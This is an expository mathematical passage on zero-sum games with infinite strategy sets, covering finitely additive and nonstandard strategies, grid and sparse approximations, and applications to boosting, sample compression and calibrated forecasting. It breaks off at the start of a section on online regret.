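If we draw a number uniformly from 1 to N, then as N grows, the probability of drawing any particular number tends to 0, the probability of an even number tends to ½, and the probability of a multiple of 10 tends to 1/10. The limit for a union of finitely many disjoint sets is the sum of their limits, but this fails for infinitely many sets, because each single integer has limit 0 while the set of all positive integers has limit 1.

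Some sets have no limiting probability. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 1/9 of the numbers up to 9, 99 or 999, but more than 5/9 of the numbers up to 19, 199 or 1,999. To complete the definition, we must choose a value for this set and compatible values for all the others. Such a choice exists, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no rule for computing the values.

A finitely additive strategy μ assigns each subset E of a player's pure strategies a probability μ(E) between 0 and 1. The whole set has probability 1, and μ(E ∪ F) = μ(E) + μ(F) whenever E and F are disjoint. A strategy is diffuse if each pure strategy has probability 0. To average a bounded function, we round its values down to multiples of 1/k, multiply each rounded value by the probability of the set where it occurs, add the finitely many products and take the limit as k grows.

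### Why the set is compact

A finitely additive strategy is a list of numbers in [0, 1], one for each subset of the pure strategies. By Tychonov's theorem, every product of compact sets is compact, so the set of all such lists is compact. The lists that obey the rules above form a closed, and therefore compact, subset, because each rule involves only a few entries and so still holds in the limit. Countable additivity involves infinitely many entries and can fail in the limit, as it does for the uniform draws from 1 to N as N grows.

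In this topology, strategies converge when the probability they give to every set converges, and the average of every bounded function then converges too. For a fixed pure strategy a of player 1, u(a, q) is therefore continuous in q, even if the payoff function is discontinuous. The one-sided theorem from the section on topology requires only this continuity. So if player 2 may use finitely additive strategies and player 1 keeps to mixed strategies with finite support, every game with bounded payoffs has a value, and player 2 has an optimal strategy.

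This value is the original lower value, since player 1 has gained no options and player 2 could already come arbitrarily close to the new strategies against any finite set of replies. So the player with the new strategies gains the whole gap between the lower and upper values. In the larger number game, a diffuse strategy for player 2 beats every number with probability 1, so the value is 0. If only player 1 has diffuse strategies, the value is 1. Heath and Sudderth proved a theorem of this kind in 1972 for statistical problems with bounded losses, in which "nature" picks an unknown state and a statistician picks a procedure. *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) presents the theorem with finitely additive strategies for nature only, and the value is then the original upper value.

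The one-sided version can help a learner. Suppose a learner facing the integer thresholds, where h_k labels every x ≥ k as 1, uses a finitely additive strategy over k that puts half its probability above every integer and half below every integer. At any x, the learner predicts 0 and 1 with probability ½ each, so it errs with probability ½ on every labelled instance. No ordinary mixture of thresholds achieves this. The learner doesn't need to draw a threshold, because it can wait for x and toss a fair coin.

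### Two diffuse strategies

When both players of the larger number game use diffuse strategies, the expected payoff depends on the order of averaging. Player 1 picks s, player 2 picks t, and player 1 wins if s ≥ t. For any fixed t, player 1's number is at least t with probability 1, so averaging over s first and then over t gives a payoff of 1. For any fixed s, player 2's number exceeds s with probability 1, so averaging over t first gives 0. *Zero-sum games with charges* (Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva, 2017) uses this game to show that Fubini's theorem, which lets us exchange the order of averaging for ordinary probabilities, fails for finitely additive ones.

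The order matters because independence doesn't determine the probability that s ≥ t. It fixes the probability that s lies in E and t lies in F as the product of the two separate probabilities, and so it fixes the probability of every finite union of such rectangles, but the event s ≥ t is not such a union. Any rectangle of positive probability has two infinite sides, so it contains pairs with s ≥ t and pairs with s < t. Every payoff from 0 to 1 is therefore consistent with the two players choosing independently.

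The expected payoff can also be undetermined when the two orders of integration agree. Flesch and colleagues change the game so that player 1 wins with an odd number if it is at least t and with an even number if it is at most t. If player 1 uses a diffuse strategy that gives the even numbers probability ½, and player 2 uses any diffuse strategy, both orders give ½, but independence again allows any value from 0 to 1. Even a single decision maker who randomises over infinitely many periods can face an ambiguous expected payoff, and Vermeulen, Flesch and Zseleva look for conditions on the payoff that rule this out.

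### Attempts to settle the payoff

In 1950, Samuel Karlin claimed that every game on the unit square with a bounded measurable payoff has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, give a counterexample to the way he computed payoffs. The players name numbers x and y from 0 to ∞, and for finite numbers player 1 receives

Φ(x − y) + ψ(x) − ψ(y),

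where Φ rises from −1 to 1 and ψ rises from 0 to 1. The payoffs at ∞ are so bad for whoever names it that neither player would. Larger finite numbers are always better, so both players put all their probability above every finite number. Player 1, averaging over y first, expects −1 + ψ(x) − 1 from naming x, which approaches −1 as x grows. Player 2, averaging over x first, also expects −1. Both players therefore expect to lose 1 in a game where one player's loss is the other's gain.

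In 1970, Elena Yanovskaya traced the error to Karlin's unjustified exchange of the order of integration. She suggested reading his result as two theorems about sequential games, in which one player moves and the other responds. According to *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Kindler also pointed out that the expected payoff may be undefined when both players use finitely additive strategies.

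One remedy is to fix an order of averaging by convention, as Heath and Sudderth did. Maitra and Sudderth (1998), in *Finitely additive stochastic games with Borel measurable payoffs*, prove that a large class of stochastic games, in which play moves from state to state, has a value when the chance moves are finitely additive. But the order chosen can determine the value, much as the order of play would. Flesch and colleagues prove that in a game with countably many pure strategies, averaging over player 2's choice first always gives the classical lower value, and averaging over player 1's choice first always gives the upper value.

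Other conventions keep the common payoff when the two orders of integration agree. When they disagree, Yanovskaya and Kindler assigned a number, while Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) took a weighted average of the two results. Flesch and colleagues instead let each player evaluate a pair of strategies by the best payoff that independence allows (an optimist) or the worst (a pessimist). With diffuse strategies in the larger number game, two optimists both expect to win and two pessimists both expect to lose. When an optimist plays a pessimist, every game has a value, but in a countable game it is again the classical lower or upper value, whichever favours the optimist. Flesch and colleagues also construct a game that has no value even though both players compute payoffs by the same rule.

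We could also restrict attention to games where we can approximate u uniformly by functions that are constant on each of finitely many rectangles, because independence then determines the payoff for every pair of strategies. But Khan and colleagues point out that these games already have a value in ordinary mixed strategies. Harris, Stinchcombe and Zame showed in 2005 that, once we merge strategies that always give the same payoffs, these are just the games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, which Glicksberg's theorem covers.

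### An equilibrium in every game

Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in finitely additive strategies, even with infinitely many players and no topology on their strategies. The equilibrium includes a joint probability over all the players' choices, which must respect independence on rectangles. The equilibrium condition is that no player gains by switching to a pure strategy.

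1. Choose a finite set of pure strategies for each player and a number ε > 0. Collect the ε-equilibria of all finite games that contain at least the chosen strategies. Every finite game has an equilibrium, so the collection is not empty.
2. Any finite number of these collections have a common member, since we can combine the chosen strategies and take the smallest ε.
3. The finitely additive probabilities on pairs of choices form a compact set, so the closures of all the collections share some joint probability.
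4. Any pure strategy a player might switch to belongs to every sufficiently large finite game, where switching gains at most ε. Average payoffs converge, so in the limit switching gains nothing.

In a finite game, the joint probability of two independent mixed strategies is their product, and the order of averaging doesn't matter. Khan and colleagues take the limit of these products instead of the limit of each player's strategy separately. The limit preserves independence because multiplication is continuous, and it gives a definite payoff because it is a probability on pairs of pure strategies. However, the same two individual strategies can have several such joint probabilities, with different payoffs.

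In Wald's version of the larger number game, with payoffs 1, 0 and −1, any two diffuse strategies form an equilibrium with any joint probability that respects independence, because a player who switched to a particular number would lose with probability 1. The equilibrium payoffs fill the interval from −1 to 1. If we keep only the limits of equilibria of finite games, three payoffs to player 1 remain: 1 if player 1's largest allowed number in the finite games is higher than player 2's, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if the two are equal.

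### The Sion–Wolfe game again

Both players of the Sion–Wolfe game want to be just below ½. A finitely additive strategy can put them there by giving probability 1 to every interval [½ − ε, ½) with ε > 0. Khan and colleagues remove dominated strategies, which reduces the game to a small table in which c is the payoff when both players are just below ½.

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | just below ½ | ½ | 1 |
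|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| just below ½ | c | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Solving the table for a general c gives the payoff (2 + c)/(5 + 2c). If both players can approach ½ equally closely, they tie, so c = 0 and the payoff is 0.4. If player 2 can always get closer, c = −1 and the payoff is 1/3. Khan and colleagues work out these two cases, and the grid values in the next section arise in the same way. If player 1 can get closer, c = 1 and the payoff is 3/7. As c increases from −1 to 1, the payoff rises from the classical lower value to the classical upper value.

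Yanovskaya's convention gives the game a value of √2 − 1, or about 0.414. This corresponds to setting c = √2 − 1, so that the disputed payoff equals the value. The convention is consistent, but no pair of actual bids near ½ has a payoff of √2 − 1.

### Several payoffs instead of one value

In a zero-sum game with bounded payoffs, let L and U be the lower and upper values for mixed strategies with finite support. As in the two examples, the payoffs of finitely additive equilibria are exactly the numbers from L to U.

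No equilibrium payoff lies outside this range. Let r be the payoff of an equilibrium. Player 1's strategy earns at least r against every pure strategy of player 2, or player 2 would switch, so it earns at least r against every finite mixture q. For every δ > 0, some pure strategy of player 1 must then earn more than r − δ against q. Since player 2 can't hold player 1 below r by announcing q, r ≤ U. The same argument for player 2 gives r ≥ L.

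Let r be any number from L to U. By the one-sided theorem, player 2 has a finitely additive strategy q* that holds every pure strategy of player 1 to at most L, and player 1 has a strategy p* that gets at least U against every pure strategy of player 2. The payoff of this pair is at most L if we average over player 2's choice first, and at least U if we average over player 1's choice first. Each order defines a joint probability, and some weighted average of the two has payoff exactly r. Neither player gains by switching to a pure strategy, since player 1 would get at most L and player 2 would lose at least U.

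A game has a single equilibrium payoff exactly when it has a value in finite-support strategies. Otherwise the gap becomes a range of equilibrium payoffs. An equilibrium payoff between L and U is not a value in the sense of the minimax theorem, because player 1's strategy guarantees it only against pure strategies and their finite mixtures. Against another finitely additive strategy, the payoff depends on which joint probability is used. In Wald's game, the same pair of diffuse strategies can give a payoff of −1 or 1.

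Khan and colleagues accept this consequence. They regard it as a preconception that a zero-sum game must have one value, and they argue that a game on a continuum is incomplete until we specify which large finite games it represents. This view is reasonable for a model of bidding, where actual bids come in pennies, but it is less helpful to a learner who needs an error bound. Even if some equilibrium has payoff r < U, no ordinary mixed strategy with finite support guarantees an error of at most r.

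### Priors with infinitesimal weights

Duanmu and colleagues repair the statistical version of the problem by using probabilities from nonstandard analysis. In this version, nature is player 1 and the statistician, who incurs the loss, is player 2. A prior is a probability distribution over the unknown states, so it is a mixed strategy for nature. Nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, extends the real numbers with infinitesimals and with integers larger than every ordinary integer. If K is such an infinite integer, a prior can give each of K states the weight 1/K, and the weights add up to 1.

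Their theorem applies to every statistical decision problem and every convex set of procedures, without assuming compactness, continuity or boundedness. The upper value equals the largest expected loss that nature can force with a nonstandard prior, rounded to the nearest real number, or to infinity if it is infinite. For the proof, take any v below the upper value and any finite list of procedures. A separating-hyperplane argument, as in the finite minimax theorem, gives an ordinary prior with finite support under which every procedure on the list has expected loss above v. Saturation, a property of nonstandard models that here replaces the finite intersection property used in compactness proofs, then gives a single nonstandard prior that does this for all procedures and all such v.

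In the larger number game, nature names an infinite integer, which beats every ordinary mixed strategy of the statistician. In a less familiar game, the state θ and the statistician's guess a are real numbers, and there are no data. The loss is |θ − a| if θ − a is rational and 0 otherwise. The statistician may randomise over countably many guesses.

If the statistician goes first, some guess a₀ has a positive probability w. Nature can choose θ = a₀ + N for an arbitrarily large integer N, and the expected loss is at least wN, so the upper value is infinite. The real numbers split into uncountably many classes, with two numbers in the same class when their difference is rational. If nature goes first with an ordinary prior, only countably many of these classes can have positive probability. The statistician can pick a guess from a class of probability 0 and have an expected loss of 0, so the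 lower value is 0.

A nonstandard prior closes this infinite gap. Duanmu and colleagues make an infinite list that includes every ordinary procedure but behaves like a finite list. For each procedure on the list, they take one guess it makes with positive probability and shift that guess by the same infinite integer. They then spread the prior evenly over the resulting states. The shift is large enough to outweigh the infinitesimal weight on each state, so every ordinary procedure has infinite expected loss.

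When losses are bounded, the two repairs agree, because rounding a nonstandard prior's probability for each ordinary set to the nearest ordinary number gives a finitely additive prior with the same expected losses. This yields the Heath–Sudderth theorem. The theorem doesn't cover the rational-difference problem, where the loss is unbounded. The order of integration causes no problem for either repair, because the statistician's strategies remain ordinary.

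Duanmu and colleagues prove that a sequence of ordinary priors with finite support is enough when the states form a totally bounded metric space, meaning that finitely many balls of any given radius cover it, and a single bound limits how fast every procedure's loss can change with the state. The larger number game shows that neither condition is enough alone. If we place the integers at the points 1, ½, 1/3 and so on, the space is totally bounded, but the loss jumps across ever smaller distances. If we leave them at 1, 2, 3 and so on, the loss changes at a limited rate, but no finite number of small balls covers the space.

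### Can anyone play such a strategy?

A player can't carry out a diffuse strategy on the integers by tossing coins. If a procedure tosses coins, stops with probability 1 and prints an integer, each output depends on a finite string of tosses. The probability of printing n is then the sum of the probabilities of the strings that lead to n, and these sums add up to 1 over all n, so the procedure produces an ordinary mixed strategy. Even if two players could draw from diffuse strategies, it would be unclear who should expect to win.

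Khan and colleagues reply that finitely additive strategies stand for limits of strategies in large finite games, which people can play. Anyone who rejects them, they argue, needs a principled reason to reject finite approximation. This reply works for someone who knows which finite games the model stands for. In the larger number game, naming N is best under a cap of N but loses to an opponent who names N + 1. A player who is unsure of the cap can't use the limiting strategy to decide what to name.

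The objection has less force when only the adversary's strategy is finitely additive or nonstandard, because nobody has to sample from it. Duanmu and colleagues show that, if the upper value is finite, any procedure that attains it also minimises expected loss, up to an infinitesimal, under nature's least favourable nonstandard prior. The statistician can use that prior to check an ordinary procedure and then play that procedure.

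## Approximating an infinite game by finite ones

Khan and colleagues use an infinite game to represent large finite games, but finite versions of the same infinite game can have different values. What we can learn about the original game from a finite version depends on how we build it. We can limit one player to finitely many strategies, restrict both players to strategies on a grid, or replace a mixed strategy with a short list of pure strategies drawn at random from it.

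### Limiting one player

Let player 1 keep only a finite set F of pure strategies, while player 2 keeps all of B. Player 1 has lost options, so the value v(F) of this game is at most the lower value of the original. If instead player 2 keeps only a finite set G and player 1 keeps all of A, the value w(G) is at least the upper value. Therefore

v(F) ≤ lower value ≤ upper value ≤ w(G).

Both restricted games have a value by Peck's theorem, which covers every game in which at least one player has finitely many strategies. When payoffs are 0 or 1, such a game is in effect finite. If F has n strategies, player 2's strategies give at most 2^n different columns of zeros and ones. Hanneke and colleagues keep one strategy for each column, which doesn't change the lower or upper value.

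Sometimes very small sets are enough to determine the value of an infinite game. In the game on [0, 1] with payoff (x − y)², F = {0, 1} and G = {½} both give the value ¼.

Adding strategies to F never lowers v(F). Since a mixed strategy with finite support uses only finitely many pure strategies, we can choose F so that v(F) is as close as we like to the lower value for such strategies. Similarly, adding strategies to G never raises w(G), and we can choose G so that w(G) is as close as we like to the upper value. If the lower and upper values differ, enlarging F and G does not close the gap. In the larger number game, for example, v(F) = 0 and w(G) = 1 for all finite sets of numbers F and G.

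*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* restricts one player at a time to multiples of 1/n, for even n ≥ 4. The value is 1/3 when player 1 is restricted and 3/7 when player 2 is, which are the lower and upper values of the original game. Player 1 can guarantee 1/3 with two grid points, by playing 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. In both restricted games, the unrestricted player's optimal strategy includes a point that the opponent cannot play, between 1/2 and the grid point just below it.

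### A grid for both players

Now let both players choose from the grid 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. This game is finite and has a value v(n), but we can no longer tell in advance whether v(n) is above or below the original game's value, because both players have lost options. If the payoff varies slowly, the two values are close. Suppose there is a number L such that moving either player's strategy by a distance s, with the other's fixed, changes the payoff by at most L·s.

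Let p be an optimal strategy for player 1 in the grid game, and let player 2 answer with any y in [0, 1]. Some grid point y′ is within 1/(2n) of y, so

u(p, y) ≥ u(p, y′) − L/(2n) ≥ v(n) − L/(2n).

Player 1 can therefore guarantee v(n) − L/(2n) in the original game. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most v(n) + L/(2n) by playing an optimal grid strategy. The lower and upper values both lie between these two numbers, so they differ by at most L/n for every n. They are therefore equal, and the common value is within L/(2n) of v(n).

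The proof only has to bound how much worse a grid strategy does when the opponent leaves the grid, not how much a player loses by staying on it. The error bound can be exact, as in the game where player 2 loses |y − 1/(2n)| whatever player 1 does. Here L = 1, the value is 0, and player 2 loses 1/(2n) at the best grid point. Usually the error is smaller. For (x − y)² we can take L = 2, so the value on a grid with n = 5 is guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the true value. Player 2 cannot choose ½ on that grid and has to toss a coin between 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a value of 0.26 instead of 0.25.

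If the payoff is continuous but has no such L, the same proof works with L/(2n) replaced by the largest change in payoff over a distance of 1/(2n). That change goes to zero as n grows, because a continuous function on the closed unit square is uniformly continuous. Ville compared restricted and unrestricted games in this way in his 1938 proof.

### When the grid gives the wrong answer

The payoff in the Sion–Wolfe game jumps on the lines y = x and y = x + ½. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* solves the game with both players restricted to multiples of 1/n and finds that the solution depends on whether n is even or odd. When n is odd, no grid point lies on the line y = x + ½, so the zeros on that line disappear from the payoff table. The paper therefore also tests three ways of restoring a line of zeros.

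| Grid | Where the second line of zero payoffs lies | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n even | y = x + ½, as in the original | 2/5 |
| n odd | nowhere | 3/7 |
| n odd | on both neighbouring lines, ½ − 1/(2n) and ½ + 1/(2n) above x | 2/5 |
| n odd | only on the upper line, ½ + 1/(2n) above x | 1/3 |
| n odd | only on the lower line, ½ − 1/(2n) above x | 1/2 |

Once n is at least 4 or 5, refining the grid does not change any of these values, so their limits are 2/5, 3/7, 1/3 and 1/2. The last limit is above 3/7, the upper value of the infinite game.

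For even n, the grid game uses the original payoff. Its value must lie between those of the two one-sided games, because freeing player 2 from the grid can only lower the value and freeing player 1 can only raise it. This is why 2/5 falls between 1/3 and 3/7. But neither player can guarantee 2/5 against an opponent who can leave the grid. On the even grid, player 1's only optimal strategy plays 0 with probability 1/5, the last grid point below ½ with probability 1/5, and 1 with probability 3/5. If player 2 chooses a number between that grid point and ½, it beats the first two and loses to the third, which leaves player 1 with an expected payoff of 1/5. Player 2's optimal grid strategy does equally badly if player 1 chooses a number in the same gap, which raises the expected payoff to 3/5. The step in the continuous proof that moves a strategy to its nearest grid point fails here, because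 a tiny move can change the payoff by 1 or more.

The 1/2 has a different cause. The modified payoff differs from the original only in a strip of width 1/(2n), but it is the payoff of another infinite game, whose rules use ½ − 1/(2n) in place of ½. As we saw earlier, that game has value 1/2 however small the change, while a number slightly above ½ gives 1/3. The grid gives the correct values of these neighbouring games, but the value jumps as this number passes ½. When the value is 1/2, both players have optimal strategies on the grid, so restricting them to it does not change the value, and the whole discrepancy comes from the altered payoff.

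Restricting one player at a time to finitely many strategies is therefore the better way to compute bounds for a discontinuous game. It gives valid bounds for any payoff, whereas restricting both players to a grid can give a value outside the interval between the lower and upper values.

### Replacing a mixed strategy with a short list

Even in a finite game, an optimal strategy may mix a huge number of pure strategies. Althöfer, in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994), and, independently, Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, showed that mixing a small number of pure strategies does nearly as well.

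Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let player 1 have n pure strategies, and let q be a mixed strategy that holds player 1 to at most v. Draw k pure strategies independently from q, and let player 2 play each entry of the list with probability 1/k. Against a fixed strategy a of player 1, the expected payment is an average of k independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with mean at most v. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this average reaches v + ε by exp(−2kε²). The probability that this happens for at least one of the n strategies is at most n·exp(−2kε²), which is below 1 when

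k > ln n / (2ε²).

So some list of that length keeps player 1's expected payoff below v + ε, whatever strategy player 1 uses. With ε = 0.1, a list of 346 is enough when n = 1,000, and a list of 691 is enough when n = 1,000,000.

The length depends only on the number of the opponent's strategies, so player 2 may have infinitely many. Lipton and Young apply the result to a game in which player 2 picks a program, player 1 picks an input, and the payoff is the amount of resources the program uses on that input. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then even though there are 2^100 inputs of 100 bits, a uniform choice among 3,466 programs has a worst-case expected payoff within 0.1 of the best randomised algorithm's.

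In general, the length of the list must grow with the logarithm of the number of the opponent's choices. Suppose player 2 picks one of 20 numbers, and player 1 picks 10 of them and wins if player 2's number is included. Player 1 has 184,756 choices, and if player 2 draws uniformly from all 20 numbers, player 1 wins with probability ½. If player 2 draws from a list with at most 10 different numbers, player 1 can pick all of them and win every time. If there are 2N numbers and player 1 picks N, player 1 has fewer than 2^(2N) choices, while player 2 needs more than N different numbers on the list to have any chance of winning. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) credits Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi with proving in 2007 that the general bounds are optimal. It also notes that finding the best list of a given length is intractable in general, even in zero-sum games.

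A list is also easy to check. Computing the worst payment it allows proves an upper bound on the value, no matter how the list was found. *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* (2026) uses short lists as certificates of this kind.

### Infinitely many opposing strategies

When n is infinite, so is ln n, but many of player 1's strategies may be nearly interchangeable. In the larger number game, player 1's number s wins with probability q(1) + … + q(s). If we list the ten numbers at which this sum first reaches 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%, then for every s, the share of the list that s beats is within 0.05 of its probability of winning against q. If q is uniform on 1 to 1,000, the list is 50, 150, …, 950. So ten numbers are enough to approximate any mixed strategy q against all of player 1's infinitely many replies. The list is no better for player 2 than q, though, because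 a large enough s beats every number on it.

The general statement uses the VC dimension d of a 0/1 game, meaning the VC dimension of the rows of its payoff matrix. As before, we draw k strategies from q, and for the proof we also draw a second list of k.

1. Suppose the first list misjudges some strategy a, so that the share of the list that a beats is more than ε away from its probability under q. If kε² ≥ 2, the second list is accurate enough at least half the time for the two lists to disagree about a by more than ε/2.
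2. Whether they disagree depends only on which of the 2k drawn strategies a beats. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (2k + 1)^d patterns on 2k points, however many strategies player 1 has.
3. Swapping the i-th entries of the two lists doesn't change the probability of anything. For a fixed pattern, the disagreement is therefore an average of k terms with random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds ε/2 by 2·exp(−kε²/8).

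The probability that the first list misjudges any strategy is at most 4(2k + 1)^d·exp(−kε²/8). In effect, d·ln(2k + 1) replaces ln n, and the bound still tends to zero as k grows. The constants are crude. For d = 1 and ε = 0.1, this argument requires about 9,000 draws, while the larger number game needs ten. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) uses a later refinement in which the length is at most a constant times d/ε².

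Player 1's lists depend in the same way on the VC dimension d* of the columns. By Assouad's result, d* is less than 2^(d+1), and it can be exponential in d. So one player may have a short list while the other needs a very long one.

### Boosting with few votes

The minimax theorem turns weak hypotheses into an accurate weighted vote, and the sampling bound limits how many votes are needed. In the finite game, player 1 chooses one of m training examples, player 2 chooses a hypothesis, and player 2 loses 1 if the hypothesis errs on that example. Even if the hypothesis class is infinite, the game is effectively finite, because hypotheses can label m examples in at most 2^m ways. Suppose that for every distribution over the examples, some hypothesis errs with probability at most ½ − γ. Then the value of the game is at most ½ − γ, and some list of more than ln m / (2γ²) hypotheses has fewer than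 half its members err on each example. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, a majority vote of 346 hypotheses can classify the whole training set correctly.

Repeated play finds such a list without sampling. Let player 1 run multiplicative weights on the examples, and in each round let player 2 answer with a hypothesis that errs with probability at most ½ − γ under the current weights. After T rounds, the share of the T hypotheses that err on any given example is at most

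½ − γ + √(ln m / (2T)),

which is below ½ when T > ln m / (2γ²), the same number as before. Freund and Schapire derive boosting from repeated play of this kind, and the popular algorithm AdaBoost also needs a number of hypotheses proportional to ln m / γ², according to *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022).

The vote makes no errors on the training set. The same paper bounds its error on new random examples by order d·ln(m/d)·ln m / (γ²m), where d is now the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, omitting a term that accounts for an unrepresentative sample. One of the two logarithms arises because the number of votes grows with m. We can remove that growth by sampling hypotheses from the finished vote. Player 2 is drawing hypotheses here, so the relevant measure is the dual VC dimension d* of the class, the size of the largest set of hypotheses on which the instances produce every pattern.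 *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (2018) uses this method, boosting until every example has a clear majority and then sampling a number of hypotheses that doesn't depend on m.

### Compressing a sample

The smallest axis-parallel rectangle around a set of points in the plane is determined by at most four of them. If some axis-parallel rectangle separates the positive examples in a sample from the negative ones, a learner can recover every label from at most four examples. A sample compression scheme does this for a general hypothesis class. It keeps a few labelled examples and perhaps a few extra bits, from which a fixed rule reconstructs a function that agrees with the entire sample. In 1986 Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class of finite VC dimension d has such a scheme whose size doesn't grow with the sample size m. Boosting gave a size of order d·log m, and Moran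 and Yehudayoff removed the log m with the sampling bound.

The finite game uses a sample of m examples that some hypothesis in the class fits. Player 1 picks one example from the sample. Player 2 picks at most s of the examples, where s is proportional to d, and a fixed learning rule turns them into a hypothesis.

1. Since the class has finite VC dimension, for every distribution over the sample some choice of s examples leads to a hypothesis that is correct with probability at least 2/3.
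2. By von Neumann's theorem, player 2 has a mixed strategy that is correct with probability at least 2/3 on each example.
3. Sampling with ε = 1/8 replaces it with a list of T small sets, with T proportional to d*. At least 2/3 − 1/8 = 13/24 of the resulting hypotheses are correct on each example, so their majority vote is correct on all of them.
4. The scheme keeps the union of the T sets, along with enough bits to say which example belongs to which set. To reconstruct the function, it applies the learning rule to each set again and takes the vote.

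The sampling error of 1/8 does not change the majority vote because it is smaller than 1/6, the margin between 2/3 and 1/2. The scheme keeps on the order of d·d* examples. For half-spaces in r dimensions, d and d* are both at most r, but for some classes d* is exponential in d, and so is the number of examples the scheme keeps.

Cai and colleagues removed the exponential in November 2026, using a proof found by a system of AI agents. Their scheme keeps on the order of d²·log² d examples and doesn't sample hypotheses. It fixes an order on the hypotheses in advance and keeps a set W of sample points. Hypotheses that agree on W form a group, and there are at most (|W| + 1)^d groups. The first hypothesis in each group represents it, so anyone who knows W can list the representatives. The main step in the proof is choosing W so that some mixture of representatives errs with probability at most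 ¼ at every sample point.

The rest follows the proof by repeated play, with player 2 choosing among the representatives and player 1 among the sample points. After about 8d·log₂(|W| + 1) rounds, the average regret is below ¼, so the averaged mixture errs with probability below ½ on every sample point and its weighted vote is always correct there. The scheme stores player 1's answers with their labels, and the reconstruction replays the algorithm from them. A short list of the opponent's moves therefore describes player 2's strategy, which may spread over a great many hypotheses. The length of the list depends on the logarithm of the number of representatives, not on d*.

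These votes usually lie outside the class. In *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, Chernikov (2026) constructs schemes that always reconstruct a member of the class. Their size is exponential in d, and Chernikov notes that Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture of a size proportional to d is still open.

### Calibrated forecasts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can achieve this in the long run whatever the weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and gives a short proof that he found in 1995.

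The finite game lasts T days. Each day player 1, the rainmaker, decides whether it rains, and player 2 announces one of the N forecasts 1/(2N), 3/(2N), …, (2N − 1)/(2N). They choose simultaneously, and both remember all earlier days. Player 2's loss is the calibration score, which is the distance between each day's forecast and the frequency of rain on days with that forecast, averaged over all T days. By von Neumann's theorem, player 2 can guarantee a low expected score if there is a good reply to each mixed strategy of the rainmaker when that strategy is known in advance.

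A forecaster who knows the rainmaker's strategy can compute the probability of rain on day t given the history so far and round it to the nearest of the N forecasts, which leaves two errors.

- Rounding moves each probability by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the score.
- The weather also varies by chance around its probabilities. On the days with a given forecast d, let n(d) be their number. The differences between the weather (1 for rain, 0 for dry) and its probability have mean zero given the past, so their sum has variance at most E[n(d)]/4 and expected size at most ½√E[n(d)]. Adding this up over the N forecasts gives at most ½√(NT), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and dividing by T leaves ½√(N/T).

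If T ≥ N³, the second error is also at most 1/(2N), so the expected score is at most 1/N. By the minimax theorem, one randomised procedure achieves this against every rainmaker. For example, with ten possible forecasts, 1,000 days are enough for an expected score of at most 0.1.

The calibration score is discontinuous in the forecasts. If it rains every other day and the forecaster always announces 0.5, the score is 0 over an even number of days. If the forecaster instead announces a slightly different number near 0.5 each day, each forecast occurs only once, so the frequency of rain for it is 0 or 1 and the score is about ½. The bound for slowly varying payoffs therefore doesn't apply, but Hart doesn't need it. He restricts only the forecaster, player 2, to a grid. A forecaster who could announce any number can still stay on the grid, so the restricted game gives an upper bound for the original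 one.

*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) instead uses the smooth calibration error, which changes gradually as the forecasts move. The forecaster's grid can then be as fine as 1/T, so rounding adds almost no error. The same exchange of order gives a total error of order √T over all days, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can improve on this rate.

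For the ordinary score, Hart's bound on the total error is of order T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent in 2025 without giving a number, and Dai and Fishelson (2026) reduced it to 0.66294 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Like Hart's, their proof first assumes that the forecaster knows the probabilities and then uses the minimax theorem to remove that assumption, but it replaces simple rounding with a better rule. The best lower bound has an exponent of 0.54389, according to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026).

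The minimax step also doesn't give the forecaster a usable method. A pure strategy specifies a forecast after every possible history, so the number of pure strategies is doubly exponential in T, and solving the finite game directly is computationally infeasible. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gave the first efficient forecaster with an error exponent below 2/3. This forecaster estimates the unknown probabilities and corrects for errors in those estimates as it goes, so it never has to solve the game.

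## Exchanging the order of play in online prediction

Hart made the forecasting game finite and applied the minimax theorem to all T days at once. For online prediction with an infinite hypothesis class, learning theorists usually exchange the order of play one round at a time. Each exchange requires a minimax equality for that round, and whether the equality holds depends on what the learner has to announce before the adversary moves.

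### The regret game

Player 1 is the adversary and player 2 is the learner. Let F be the learner's set of moves, typically a hypothesis class, and let Z be the adversary's, typically the labelled instances (x, y). In round t the learner announces a mixed strategy q_t over F, the adversary answers with some z_t, and the learner draws f_t from q_t and loses ℓ(f_t, z_t), a number between 0 and 1. After T rounds the learner pays the regret

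R = Σ ℓ(f_t, z_t) − inf over f in F of Σ ℓ(f, z_t).

Both players remember the earlier rounds, so the value of the game is a nested expression:

V_T = inf over q₁ of sup over z₁ of E … inf over q_T of sup over z_T of E[R].

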